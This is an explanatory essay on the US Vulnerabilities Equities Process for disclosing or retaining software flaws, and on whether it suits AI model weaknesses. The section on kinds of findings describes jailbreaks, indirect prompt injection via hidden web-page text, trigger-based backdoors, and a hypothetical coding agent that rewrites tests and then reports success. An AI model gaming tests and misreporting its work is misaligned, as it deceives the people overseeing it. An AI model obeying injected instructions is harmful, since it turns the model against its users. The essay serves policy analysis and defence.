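# The Vulnerabilities Equities Process as a model for disclosing or stockpiling weaknesses in AI models

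## What are software vulnerabilities and AI model weaknesses?

A software vulnerability is a fault in a program that lets someone make the program do things its makers did not intend. When a government agency finds a vulnerability in a product that both its own citizens and its intelligence targets use, it can tell the maker, whose repair will then protect everyone, including the targets. Or it can retain the vulnerability, meaning keep it secret, usually to spy or attack with it, which leaves its own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it. US agencies make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets out for vulnerabilities that are new and not publicly known. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome, whether in defence, spying, law enforcement, trade or foreign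 relations.

Governments can also find weaknesses in AI models built by their own companies or by their rivals. How well the VEP can guide their response depends partly on how closely these weaknesses resemble software flaws.

The conflict between protecting one's own systems and exploiting an adversary's is fairly recent. *Nobody But Us*, Buchanan's essay for the Hoover Institution, compares two cipher machines of the Second World War. The Allies broke the German Enigma while the United States guarded its own SIGABA, and because the machines were different, breaking one did not weaken the other. Today governments, criminals and ordinary people use the same operating systems and phones. If the United States leaves a hole in Windows open to reach an adversary's military, others may use it against the large part of the US government that runs Windows. A foreign army that uses its own radios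 and encryption still poses no such dilemma, but Buchanan thinks such cases are a smaller share of intelligence work than they were a few decades ago. They still matter for AI, because a rival's military may use a model that nobody at home uses.

### One bug from discovery to repair

Security specialists use "vulnerability" more narrowly than most people do. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) quotes the definition used by the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the main public catalogue of software flaws. Under that definition, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit, harming the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. This means an attacker can read what should be secret, alter what should stay fixed, or stop the component from working.

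The Heartbleed bug, discovered in 2014, shows how such a flaw can arise. It was in OpenSSL, a free code library that many web servers use to encrypt their traffic. One feature let a computer check that a connection was still alive by sending a short message, stating its length, and getting the same message back. The programmer who added the feature in 2011 forgot to make the code verify the stated length, and the colleague who reviewed it missed the omission. If a request overstated the length, the server could send back the message plus whatever was next to it in memory. OpenSSL released the faulty version in March 2012.

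For the next two years Heartbleed was a zero-day, an exploitable flaw unknown to the maker and the public. The name refers to the zero days the maker has had to repair it. An exploit is code or a technique that uses a flaw. In *The Heartbleed Bug* (2014), the security firm Codenomicon, one of the two finders, described how its engineers tried the flaw on the firm's own services. They obtained secret encryption keys, passwords, emails and business documents, and left no trace in the logs.

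Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, reported the Heartbleed bug to the OpenSSL team on 1 April 2014. Codenomicon found it independently and on 3 April took it to Finland's national cyber security centre, which began verifying it and contacting the affected makers. Both finders were following the custom of coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and gives it time to prepare a fix before the public hears. Google's bug-hunting team normally allows 90 days. But others released the details of Heartbleed before the Finnish centre had finished its work.

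On 7 April OpenSSL issued a patch, which is corrected code that replaces the faulty code. It added the missing check, so patched servers ignore any request whose stated length is false. The correction was only a few lines long, and anybody could confirm that it worked. But a patch protects only the machines whose owners install it, and more than 300,000 public web servers were still vulnerable in late June. Owners also had to replace their encryption keys, in case somebody had already copied them.

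A press report soon alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, had known of Heartbleed and kept quiet. The White House denied it. In *Heartbleed*, Daniel (2014), President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, defended sometimes withholding a flaw because disclosure can deprive the government of intelligence that would have stopped a terrorist attack or exposed hackers already at work in American networks. Daniel nonetheless thought that "a huge stockpile of undisclosed vulnerabilities" would not serve the national interest while it left the public unprotected. The government can also still exploit some targets after disclosing a flaw. As Buchanan points out, targets remain vulnerable until they install the update, and less sophisticated ones often fail to do so.

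### "Nobody but us"

The NSA has long used an approach called "nobody but us", or NOBUS, to ease the dilemma. The agency tries to close off methods of interception that others could use and to keep those that only the United States can use. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of an encryption weakness that could be exploited only with "four acres of Cray" supercomputers. He saw no ethical or legal duty to get such a flaw patched.

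Buchanan describes a weakness that the NSA may have exploited. Much of the world's encryption software relies on a few shared prime numbers, and by one estimate a machine costing several hundred million dollars could crack one a year. Cracking a single well-chosen prime would open two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks, the encrypted links that organisations use to carry private traffic over the internet. Nobody outside the NSA knows for certain whether it has done this.

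Such an advantage can come from money, computing power, access to undersea cables, or legal power over American companies. A claim of NOBUS is much weaker when it rests only on knowledge of a flaw, because others may notice the same mistake. Finding Heartbleed took no supercomputer, and two teams found it at almost the same time. The rediscovery rate is the share of secretly held flaws that someone else finds within a given period, and an agency that retains a flaw is betting that this rate is low. Buchanan asks how an agency could ever establish that another state cannot develop the same method, and argues that the NOBUS era is ending as adversaries catch up.

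### How a trained model differs from written code

People write ordinary software as instructions, and a fault in it can usually be traced to a particular place in the code. Heartbleed, for example, was one missing check in one feature. Engineers also write the code that runs a modern AI model, but the model's behaviour comes from its parameters, a very long list of numbers that nobody writes by hand. A training program feeds the model examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a vast number of times. What the model learns is spread across the numbers, so when it misreads a road sign there is often no faulty line to correct. Cattell and colleagues list the remedies as retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining what it is for.

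They describe two further differences. First, everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, so a report that a spam filter let through one unwanted email is of little use to its maker. Even thousands of such reports may change little, but a report of an easy way to get past the filter is useful. Second, there is no clear line between a model that has been exploited and one that hasn't. A server either has the Heartbleed flaw or does not, but a chatbot might refuse a forbidden request nineteen times and grant it the twentieth, and someone has to decide whether that counts as an exploit.

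*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's classification of attacks, notes that cryptographers can often prove a method secure under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for the machine-learning methods in wide use, so developers adopt defences because they appear to work.

Where the model runs also matters. A hosted model runs only on its provider's computers, and users reach it over the internet. The provider can change it for everybody at once, without a long wait for owners to install a patch. However, outsiders often cannot tell which version they are using, and they can no longer reproduce a problem after it is repaired. Coordinated disclosure can still work for hosted models. When researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal pieces of its training data, they told OpenAI privately and published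 after 90 days.

Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama family, have parameters that anyone can download. Their developers can publish better versions but cannot recall the copies already downloaded, many of which other people have built into their own products. Anyone with a copy can also study the parameters directly, whereas users of a hosted model can usually only send it inputs and see the outputs.

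An agency that retains a weakness in a hosted model may lose the use of it if the provider accidentally fixes it in a routine update. A weakness in an open-weight model remains in old copies for as long as somebody runs them, but everyone else has the same chance to find it.

### The kinds of finding

A model weakness is a property of a trained model that lets someone make it act against the intentions of its developer or operator. The term covers several different kinds of weakness, and some research findings about models are not weaknesses.

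The oldest kind of weakness concerns inputs that a model gets wrong. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the model misjudge it. Vassilev and colleagues mention the well-known example of image-recognition systems that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs. A robustness finding is a result about the inputs on which a model fails. Such a weakness may also transfer, meaning that other models share it. An agency that discovers how to fool a rival's model may therefore have found a weakness in its own.

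Chatbots introduced a new kind of weakness. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the refusal. For example, a company's chatbot that refuses to write rude verses about customers might write them if a user asks for a scene in a play whose villain recites some. Here the user is the attacker, and the jailbreak bypasses a restriction that the developer chose to impose.

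Language models take in their operator's instructions and the material they are working on as one stream of text, and they do not reliably keep the two apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker can exploit this without ever using the chatbot, by hiding instructions in material the model will read. For example, a user might ask an AI agent (a model that can take actions such as browsing the web) to summarize a recipe. If the web page contains a line, invisible to human readers, telling any AI to recommend a certain brand of flour, the summary may recommend it. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from cases where the user types the injected instructions. Recommending flour is harmless, but the same technique could do real harm if the agent had access to the user's email.

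A backdoor is a weakness that someone puts in on purpose. An attacker who controls the model or part of its training data can make it behave normally except when a chosen trigger appears. The standard example of a trigger is a small square of white pixels. The model classifies photographs correctly unless they contain the square, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose. The trigger must rarely occur by chance, or users would soon notice the errors.

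Interpretability findings describe how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Researchers might find a pattern of activity that grows strong whenever a conversation refers to a particular bridge, then discover that boosting it makes the model bring up the bridge in answers about cooking. This finding describes how part of the model works and is not itself a flaw. If researchers learned the same about the pattern behind a model's refusals, the knowledge could help its developer strengthen them and an attacker switch them off.

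Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. If the logs of a coding agent whose task is to make a program pass its tests show that it repeatedly rewrites the tests instead of the program and then reports success, the agent seems to have learned to aim for passing tests rather than a working program. The logs are not conclusive, because the agent may have misunderstood its instructions. Finding out would require varying the task.

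### Which of them resemble a software bug?

Of the weaknesses in AI models, backdoors are the most like software vulnerabilities. A backdoor is a definite defect with a specific trigger, and anyone who knows the trigger can show that it works. It also fits the NOBUS ("nobody but us") idea better than most accidental flaws do, because its maker holds a secret that others would have to guess or uncover. The NSA planted such a weakness in an encryption standard, and Buchanan recounts that only those who knew about it could use it.

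Prompt injection closely resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker sends commands to a database through a form meant only for data. It can also let attackers steal or alter information, and some cases in software built around language models have received CVE numbers. The severity of an attack depends largely on what the model can access. Cattell and colleagues observed in 2024 that Microsoft's bug bounty programme excluded prompt injections unless they exposed other users' privileged information.

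An attacker can keep a jailbreak or an adversarial example secret, share it or sell it, just like a software exploit. But these weaknesses are less like software bugs in nature. A jailbreak exists only relative to what the developer meant to forbid, and some developers release models without protections for others to build on. A single misread image may just be part of the error rate everyone expected. A reliable method for causing such errors is a much better candidate for the kind of decision the VEP makes.

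An interpretability finding may lead someone to a flaw but is not itself one. Misalignment is a flaw in the broad sense proposed by Cattell and colleagues, which covers any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. It fits the security definition much less well because it needs no attacker. A misaligned model may do harm even when everyone uses it as its developer intended, and knowing about the problem does not by itself give an agency a way to control the model.

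## How does the US government decide whether to disclose a software flaw?

Officials from ten departments and agencies decide together, one flaw at a time, under a charter that the White House published in November 2017. They presume that they should tell the software's maker about the flaw. An agency that wants to keep a flaw secret has to show a strong enough reason in intelligence, law enforcement or national security, and the group reconsiders that decision every year. Very little of this process is set by law, so a president could change most of it alone.

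### From secret policy to public charter

The process grew out of a classified cybersecurity directive that President George W. Bush signed in January 2008. The directive required officials to plan how the government's offensive hacking could help defend American systems. While working on that plan in 2008 and 2009, they developed a common procedure for handling newly found flaws. The resulting policy, dated 16 February 2010, was secret, and most agencies did not follow it for several years. Daniel recalled in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an article in the cybersecurity newsletter Zero Day, that only the NSA was reviewing flaws. The NSA, which had a great deal to gain from retaining flaws, reviewed its own finds internally and did not bring them to the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence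 policy.

The public learned of the process in April 2014, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, denied that the NSA had known of the Heartbleed bug. The office said the government had a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws, and that it was "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities" unless there was a clear national security or law enforcement need. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the policy under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government released a redacted version in 2016.

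A leak of NSA hacking tools then increased the pressure for openness, and on 15 November 2017 the White House published a new charter. The 2010 policy had emphasised the government's own interests, but under the charter officials are to put the public's interest in cybersecurity first unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended this compromise in a statement that Sauter (2017), in *Document*, reproduced in full. He said that disclosing every flaw would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", because adversaries would keep looking for flaws. He also argued that American disclosures were unlikely to fix the flaws adversaries were using, since the United States cannot see what they have found. That second argument depends on different parties rarely finding the same flaw. Joyce thought withholding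 every flaw was equally irresponsible, though many countries do it, and he knew of no country that discloses every flaw.

### Who takes part

The Equities Review Board meets monthly, or sooner if a case is urgent, to settle these cases. Its members come from the Departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending. The Justice Department's representatives include the FBI. The Defense Department's representatives include Cyber Command, which conducts military hacking, the part of the NSA that intercepts communications, and the part that protects American ones. Other agencies can join when they have a stake in a particular flaw.

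The NSA also serves as the secretariat, which receives submissions, circulates them to the other agencies and keeps the records. The charter put the White House cybersecurity coordinator, or an equivalent successor, in charge of the whole process. The Trump administration abolished the coordinator's post in 2018.

The U.S. government's charter defines a "newly discovered" flaw as one found since the first policy took effect in February 2010, though agencies may submit older flaws too. A flaw counts as publicly known once the product's maker is aware of it, even if nobody else is. The process does not cover careless equipment setup by an office or a product's lack of security features by design.

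### The timetable for one flaw

An imaginary case makes the deadlines easier to follow. Suppose an NSA team finds a flaw in a popular brand of home and small-office router. Anyone who sends the router a certain malformed message can take control of it without a password. Two million of these routers are in use in the United States, and a foreign government whose messages the NSA wants to read also uses them in its embassies.

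The NSA team must notify the secretariat as soon as it can, and does so on Monday 2 March. Its submission describes the flaw, lists the affected products, and recommends whether to tell the maker ("disseminate", in the charter's terms) or keep the flaw secret ("restrict"). The team recommends restricting it.

The secretariat has one business day, until 3 March, to notify the other agencies. Agencies with a stake then have five business days, until 10 March, to claim an equity and say whether they agree with the recommendation. The Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security, which helps protect civilian government networks, both object. The objectors, the NSA team and the secretariat now have seven business days to reach an agreement. They have not agreed by 19 March, so they draw up options for the board.

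The board meets on 25 March. It tries to reach a consensus and votes if it cannot. The vote produces only a preliminary determination, which any agency with an equity can contest by notifying the secretariat. A contested case goes to the National Security Council's committees. If no agency contests the determination, it becomes final.

If the board has chosen disclosure, the government should tell the maker about the flaw within seven business days where possible, in this case by 3 April. The NSA would normally do this because the agency that found a flaw is assumed to understand it best, but the NSA can ask another agency to do it. The NSA must also send the secretariat a copy of what it told the maker and check on the repair. If the maker refuses to fix the router or takes too long, the government can look for other ways to protect users.

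Even if the government meets every deadline, the maker of this router learns of the flaw more than four weeks after the NSA submits it. An appeal would lengthen the delay.

If the board retains the flaw, it reviews the decision every year until it decides to disclose the flaw, the flaw becomes public, or somebody fixes it. According to Zero Day, an agency that learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting a retained flaw must notify the secretariat, and the members then have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

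### What the board weighs

Annex B of the U.S. government's charter lists the questions for the board to consider under four headings: defence; intelligence, law enforcement and operations; commerce; and international partnerships. The defence list is by far the longest.

Several of the defensive questions are about how much damage an attacker could do: how widely people use the product, how many versions have the flaw, what access an attacker needs, and how severe the consequences would be. An attacker could do a lot of damage with the router flaw, because there are two million of these routers in the country, all of them can be reached over the internet, and whoever controls one can read or redirect much of its traffic.

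Officials also consider how likely hostile hackers are to discover the flaw. The NSA team might point out that the router has been on sale for six years and nobody has reported the problem. Homeland Security could reply that six years without a report is weaker evidence than it used to be. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), which announced that Google's bug-hunting team was replacing its 90-day policy, warned that AI has increased the risk of several parties finding the same bug.

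The board must also estimate how much good disclosure would do. Annex B lists questions about whether the maker is likely to produce an effective patch, how soon owners would install it, and what share of machines would still be unpatched a year later. The board should also consider whether attackers could work out the flaw by studying the patch, and whether enough Americans would install it to outweigh the harm from attackers learning about the flaw.

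Suppose that half of the two million routers update themselves overnight and the rest rely on owners who have never opened the settings page to update them. Disclosure would soon protect the first million, but it could put the second million in more danger. Silvanovich now considers it reasonable to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as the patch is out. An agency could therefore argue for silence on purely defensive grounds. The argument is weaker if others are likely to find the flaw anyway, because the second million would then be exposed either way, and silence would also leave the first million without a patch.

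The board also weighs the operational value of keeping the flaw secret. It considers what the flaw has already contributed to intelligence or police work, what it might contribute later, whether there is another way to get the same benefit, and whether disclosure would reveal the government's sources or methods. The NSA team says the routers would let it read the embassies' traffic. The CIA already has a source who supplies some of the same material, so the flaw is useful but not the only way to get this intelligence.

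Commerce and international partnerships get one question each, and both concern what would happen if people found out the government had known of the flaw. The router's maker is an American company with many customers abroad, who might stop trusting its products. Allied governments also use the router in their offices and would learn that the United States had left them exposed.

When weighing these answers, board members are to use "rational, objective methodologies" as far as possible, taking account of how common the product is, how much people rely on it and how severe the flaw is. But Annex B has no scores or weights, and no rule for comparing a million exposed households with one foreign government's messages, so the presumption in favour of disclosure matters a great deal in a close case. The NSA has a demonstrable interest in this router, but that interest is hard to call overriding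 when the CIA has another source, so the board would probably vote to tell the maker.

If only a foreign army used the router, most of these reasons to disclose the flaw would disappear.

### Between disclosure and secrecy

The board can also choose something in between. It can share a mitigation (a way to reduce the danger) with certain organisations without telling them what the flaw is. It can retain the flaw but limit how agencies use it, or inform other American and allied government bodies of it at a classified level. It can also tell the maker by "indirect means", a phrase that, as Zero Day notes, the charter does not explain.

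Suppose the attack on the router works only when remote management is switched on, a feature that lets the owner change the settings from elsewhere. The government could advise hospitals and water companies to switch it off. This would make them safer at once, and the NSA could keep reading the embassies' messages. But anyone who saw the advice would know which part of the router to examine, and the more organisations received it, the sooner it would reach someone who wanted to exploit the flaw. Households would remain exposed, since few of them would hear the advice.

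A classified warning to allied governments is less likely to leak, but it protects only government offices. The NSA could also limit its use of the flaw, exploiting it only against the embassies and only when it had no other way in. Targets would then have fewer chances to notice an attack and learn the method from it. Neither choice would help the American owners if somebody else found the flaw independently.

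### Flaws the board does not review

Some flaws never reach the board because the U.S. government's charter exempts those covered by agreements with partners and those involved in sensitive operations. The details are in Annex C, which is classified.

Zero Day gives two examples of such agreements. In one, an agency buys a flaw from a dealer under a non-disclosure agreement, which the dealer would want if it planned to sell the same flaw to other customers. In the other, a foreign government shares a flaw under a memorandum of understanding. The exception lets agencies obtain flaws that the dealer or ally would otherwise withhold. But each additional sale would tell more people about the flaw, which is usually a reason to get it fixed.

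The agency keeps its own record of these flaws and reports them directly to the board's chair. The other members learn how many flaws each agency has exempted. If the NSA had bought the router flaw under a non-disclosure agreement, Homeland Security might have known only that the NSA's total had gone up by one, and would have had no chance to object.

A separate rule covers equipment and encryption that the NSA has certified or approved, including products built specially for the government. Anyone in the government who finds a flaw in these must report it to the NSA, which takes responsibility for it and submits it to the process for review. The NSA therefore learns of these flaws before the other members do.

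### What is law and what is policy

The charter is an executive policy, not an act of Congress. The process itself has one basis in statute, section 6720 of Public Law 116-92, a defence act of December 2019, which appears in title 50 of the U.S. Code. The section required the Director of National Intelligence to report to the congressional intelligence committees which official in each intelligence agency decides whether a flaw must go to review, and how that official decides. An agency that significantly changes this procedure or its criteria must inform the committees within 30 days.

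The Director must also send the committees a classified report every year. It must state how many flaws agencies submitted for review, how many they disclosed to makers or the public, and how many they excluded under each category of exception. An unclassified appendix must give the number disclosed and how many of those are known to have been patched. In 2022 Congress added a duty to publish the appendix. The public is not entitled to the number submitted, so it cannot work out from the appendix how many flaws the government retained.

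The section does not require agencies to submit flaws or the government to disclose them. The 30-day rule applies only to the intelligence agencies. Cyber Command takes part in the board's discussions but is not on the statutory list of those agencies, so the rule would not require it to notify the committees if it began submitting fewer flaws.

A president could therefore change the deadlines, remove a department from the board, widen the exceptions or reverse the presumption in favour of disclosure, all without a vote in Congress. Jason Healey, a cyber policy scholar at Columbia University, told Zero Day it was easy to imagine the Trump administration making secrecy the default. The reporting duty would still apply under a new charter, because the law covers the 2017 document "or any successor document". But the law does not require a review, so if a president abolished the board without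 replacing it, the Director would have no submissions to report.

### Has the charter changed since 2017?

The government does not appear to have published a revised charter as of December 2026. It could have revised the charter secretly, since it kept the 2010 policy hidden for four years and has never made Annex C public. The essay *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, September 2026) argues that the process has to change because AI will lead to the discovery of far more flaws. The board meets once a month and weighs cases individually, so it could struggle with a large increase in submissions.

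The Trump administration has set up a separate channel for getting flaws fixed. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered a clearinghouse that uses AI to find flaws and distribute repairs faster. It launched on 14 July, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The White House (2026) named it Gold Eagle and listed its partners as industry, the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. The clearinghouse has already begun to receive reports of flaws from companies and rank them by priority.

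The White House's announcement does not mention the VEP, and it is unclear how Gold Eagle relates to it. When a maker reports a flaw in its own product to Gold Eagle, the flaw counts as publicly known under the 2017 charter, so the board does not need to decide whether to disclose it. A flaw that a government scan finds before the maker knows about it seems to meet the charter's conditions for review. If officials sent it straight to the maker, it would be fixed sooner, but the intelligence agencies would lose their chance to argue for keeping it secret.

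## What does the record show, and what do critics object to?

The US government has published two figures about its decisions on software flaws, a percentage in 2015 and a count for fiscal 2023. Neither shows how many flaws the government keeps secret. The best outside estimate, a few dozen, is ten years old. Because there is so little data, critics have mostly argued about the rules: which flaws escape review, who decides, and who can check the decisions.

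### The NSA's 91 percent

In November 2015 Admiral Michael Rogers, then director of the NSA, told a defence forum in California that the agency disclosed about 91 percent of the zero-days it discovered. Nextgov's *NSA chief says agency discloses '91 percent' of zero day bugs* (2015) applied this figure to the previous year. But the NSA's own statement began with "historically" and gave no dates, so the figure may include years when the agency alone reviewed its finds.

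The NSA's 91 percent figure was also limited to flaws in products that had "gone through our internal review process" and were "made or used in the U.S.," as quoted in Menn's report for Reuters, *NSA says how often, not when, it discloses software flaws*. EFF, the digital rights group that had sued for the policy, pointed out that the count excluded any flaw the NSA never reviewed. It also excluded flaws in products made and used only outside the U.S. Healey (2016), in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, suspected that the government might keep all of those. A senior NSA official later explained that the retained share also left out trivial flaws and flaws in software too old for its maker to update.

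Makers had already fixed some of the flaws in the other 9 percent before the NSA told them, so the agency deliberately withheld less than 9 percent of the flaws it counted.

The NSA did not say when it made its disclosures. Current and former officials told Menn that the agency often used a flaw in its own attacks before telling the maker. One former White House official thought it "a reasonable assumption" that much of the 91 percent consisted of flaws the NSA had already used to gather intelligence. During that delay, someone else may find the same flaw. A target that notices the attack can also copy the method and use it against Americans.

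The NSA also did not say how serious the disclosed flaws were. Chaouki Bekrar, whose company Zerodium pays researchers for zero-days, called reporting unexploitable flaws "a cheap way to improve your reports stats". In *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2016) made the same objection and added that the remaining 9 percent could be one flaw, ten or a thousand.

### Why the percentage says so little

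Imagine four agencies that each disclose exactly 91 percent of the flaws they review.

| Agency | Flaws reviewed | Disclosed | Kept | Serious flaws among those kept | Average wait before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 91 | 9 | 1 | 2 weeks |
| B | 1,000 | 910 | 90 | 10 | 2 weeks |
| C | 100 | 91 | 9 | 9 | 2 weeks |
| D | 100 | 91 | 9 | 1 | 2 years |

Agency B keeps ten times as many flaws secret as Agency A. If only nine of the hundred flaws that Agency C reviewed were serious, it kept all nine and disclosed only minor ones. Agency D discloses 91 flaws, as many as Agency A, but keeps them secret for an average of two years instead of two weeks.

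Agency C could even raise its disclosure rate to 95.5 percent by reviewing and disclosing another hundred trivial flaws, while keeping the same nine serious ones.

### How large is the stockpile?

Jason Healey and a class of graduate students at Columbia University spent six months trying to find out how many vulnerabilities the NSA stockpiles. Healey presented their results in August 2016 at Defcon, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, and his estimate was dozens. He had first asked the audience to guess. *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (Hackett, 2016) reports that most people raised their hands for hundreds, some for thousands and nobody for dozens.

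Healey based the estimate on interviews, public documents and budget information, and had "moderate confidence" in it. The government was probably adding fewer than ten flaws a year, whereas the NSA had probably kept dozens a year before the White House took charge of the process in 2014. Several years at the earlier rate would have produced more than a few dozen flaws, so both estimates can be right only if many of the older flaws had since been patched or disclosed, or had otherwise become useless.

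The estimate is at least compatible with the NSA's percentage. If the agency kept nine flaws a year and these were 9 percent of the total, it reviewed about a hundred a year. But Healey relied partly on what officials said, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

### The first official count

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* states that the government disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public in the fiscal year that ended in September 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions. The board had withheld the other ten in earlier years and reversed those decisions on review.

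Those ten disclosures are the best public evidence that the annual review makes a difference. The 2010 policy had no such review, so an agency could keep a flaw indefinitely once the board had agreed. But the government has not revealed how long it held the ten flaws or why it disclosed them. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that at every previous review the board must have decided that the risk had not risen enough to stop using the flaws. If the board changed its mind because criminals or foreign spies had started using them too, the public would have reason to worry about the flaws still in the stockpile.

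The number of flaws the board kept in 2023 is secret, and the number it disclosed is consistent with very different totals. If the board still disclosed 91 percent of new submissions, its 29 disclosures came from about 32 submissions and it kept three flaws, which would fit Healey's estimate. If it disclosed only half, it kept 29.

The law also requires the appendix to state how many of the 39 flaws had since been patched. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence answered that the number was unknown because the intelligence agencies do not collect it. Yet the charter tells the agency that discloses a flaw to check on its repair, so either agencies are not checking or nobody is adding up the results. Without the number, Congress cannot tell whether disclosure is making anyone safer.

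The government was supposed to publish annual appendices going back to 2018, but when Zero Day reported on the 2023 figures, only the 2023 appendix was available. The government does not appear to have published one for fiscal 2024 or 2025. The congressional intelligence committees receive fuller, classified reports, but the office of Senator Ron Wyden, who published the 2023 appendix, told Zero Day that even these do not let the committees oversee the process properly.

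### Flaws that skip the review

The exemption for flaws that agencies buy under non-disclosure agreements or receive from allies could be large. Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA was the world's biggest buyer of zero-days.

Critics disagree about how far the exemption for purchased flaws extends. Gaudion (2024), in *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile*, thinks every purchased flaw escapes review because the charter covers only "newly discovered" ones. According to Zero Day, the exemption covers only purchases under a non-disclosure agreement. That seems more likely, since the charter would hardly need an exception for such agreements if all purchases were already exempt. The 2010 policy also applied to purchased flaws, according to Schwartz and Knake (2016), in *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure*. But even on the narrower reading, a dealer can prevent the board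 from reviewing a flaw by insisting on a non-disclosure agreement, and an agency that wants to keep the flaw has no reason to object.

The exemption for "sensitive operations" may be even wider. Gaudion cites an EFF lawyer who objected that practically every offensive use of a flaw is sensitive.

The usual defence of exempting some flaws from review is that dealers and allies would stop supplying them if ten departments could discuss each one. Healey adds that some flaws need no review because keeping them puts few Americans at risk. The CIA, for example, would not need the Department of Homeland Security's permission to keep a flaw in a Russian-made air defence missile system. In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools that almost certainly came from the NSA. Even security specialists paid little attention to the ones for a Chinese firewall.

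They were much more worried about tools that exploited flaws in security products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet, which many American companies use. Healey concluded that the NSA should almost certainly have told the makers about these flaws, but that it had probably not broken the president's policy because the policy had loopholes. These cases suggest that it makes more sense to exempt a flaw because of who uses the product than because of how the government obtained the flaw.

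### The NSA's double role

The NSA finds flaws, wants to use some of them, sits on the board that decides, and runs the board's secretariat. When another agency disputes the NSA's recommendation, the NSA is therefore represented twice at the first meeting, as the agency that made the recommendation and as the secretariat. Gaudion proposes giving the secretariat to a different agency. The charter already allows this, but there is no public sign that it has happened.

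Defenders can answer that the secretariat mainly handles paperwork and that the NSA also has a duty to protect American systems. Other departments gained influence when the White House took over the process in 2014. A former official told Menn that Homeland Security was often the most vigorous "dove", arguing for disclosing flaws before somebody else found them.

It is less clear that these arguments changed the results. A serving official told Menn in 2015 that the proportion of serious flaws disclosed had not changed significantly under White House control. Healey, however, estimated that the number kept each year fell from dozens to single digits, which would be a much bigger change. Annual totals from before and after 2014 would settle the matter, but the government has never released them.

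### Secret votes

One of Wyden's aides complained to Zero Day that the public does not know how many decisions are unanimous, how many are decided on appeal, or how often "offensive agencies" outvote "defensive agencies".

The board's membership suggests that close votes are possible. Healey counts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and law enforcement among the users of flaws, and the Departments of Commerce, the Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security among the defenders. By that count, four of the ten members are users (Defense, Justice, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence) and four are defenders. If each member has one vote, the State Department and the Office of Management and Budget could decide the outcome. The division is less clear in practice, since Homeland Security, for instance, has law enforcement agencies that may want to use a flaw.

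The government has good reason to keep individual votes secret. If a foreign ministry learned that the board had voted six to four to keep a flaw in its brand of router, it would buy a different brand. But an annual total of split votes would not identify any product. Schwartz and Knake, both former National Security Council officials, made a similar case for publishing how many flaws the government discovers, how many it discloses, and how long it keeps them before disclosure. They argued that such totals would not expose the government's sources or methods. An adversary might learn roughly how many flaws the government holds, but not which products they affect. Of the three figures they wanted, the government has published only the number disclosed, and only for one year.

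### Guessing at the risk

Moussouris doubts that the board can measure the danger of keeping a flaw. Even Microsoft finds this hard with its own products, because it may know how many customers bought a program directly but not how many other companies have built the same code into medical devices, cash machines or industrial equipment. A government committee is likely to know less than Microsoft about where the code is used.

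Any other procedure would have this problem too, because a court or the NSA alone would have to judge the risk just as a board does. But the errors Moussouris describes mostly make a flaw look less dangerous than it is, because sales figures don't count hidden copies of the code. A board that relied on those figures would keep too many flaws secret, which is a good reason to insist on the presumption of disclosure when the evidence is poor.

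Matt Tait and Dave Aitel, two former intelligence agency employees who founded security consultancies, also called the process "poorly thought out guesswork", but they concluded that the additional review reformers wanted would make matters worse.

### Who speaks for the public?

When the government released the 2010 policy, civil liberties groups objected that only government agencies took part and that nobody independent oversaw them. The 2017 charter required officials to put the public's interest first but did not add any members from outside government.

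Gaudion argues that the board's criteria favour secrecy because they include more considerations of national security, law enforcement and intelligence than of industry, privacy and civil liberties. The published list does not support this, since 16 of its 25 entries concern defence against attackers and only seven concern operations. But Gaudion is right that privacy and civil liberties get little attention, as no entry mentions either.

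Giving the makers a seat on the board would defeat the purpose of the review, because a company that learned of a flaw in its own product would fix it and leave the board nothing to decide. An auditor could examine the flaws without revealing them to the makers. Gaudion therefore proposes that the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, an internal watchdog with access to classified records, audit the stockpile. Under the charter, the secretariat must keep records that would allow someone to judge how well the process works, but nobody is assigned to do so. An audit could establish how often agencies use the exemptions and whether the annual reviews are more than a formality. It would not give the public a voice in the decisions.

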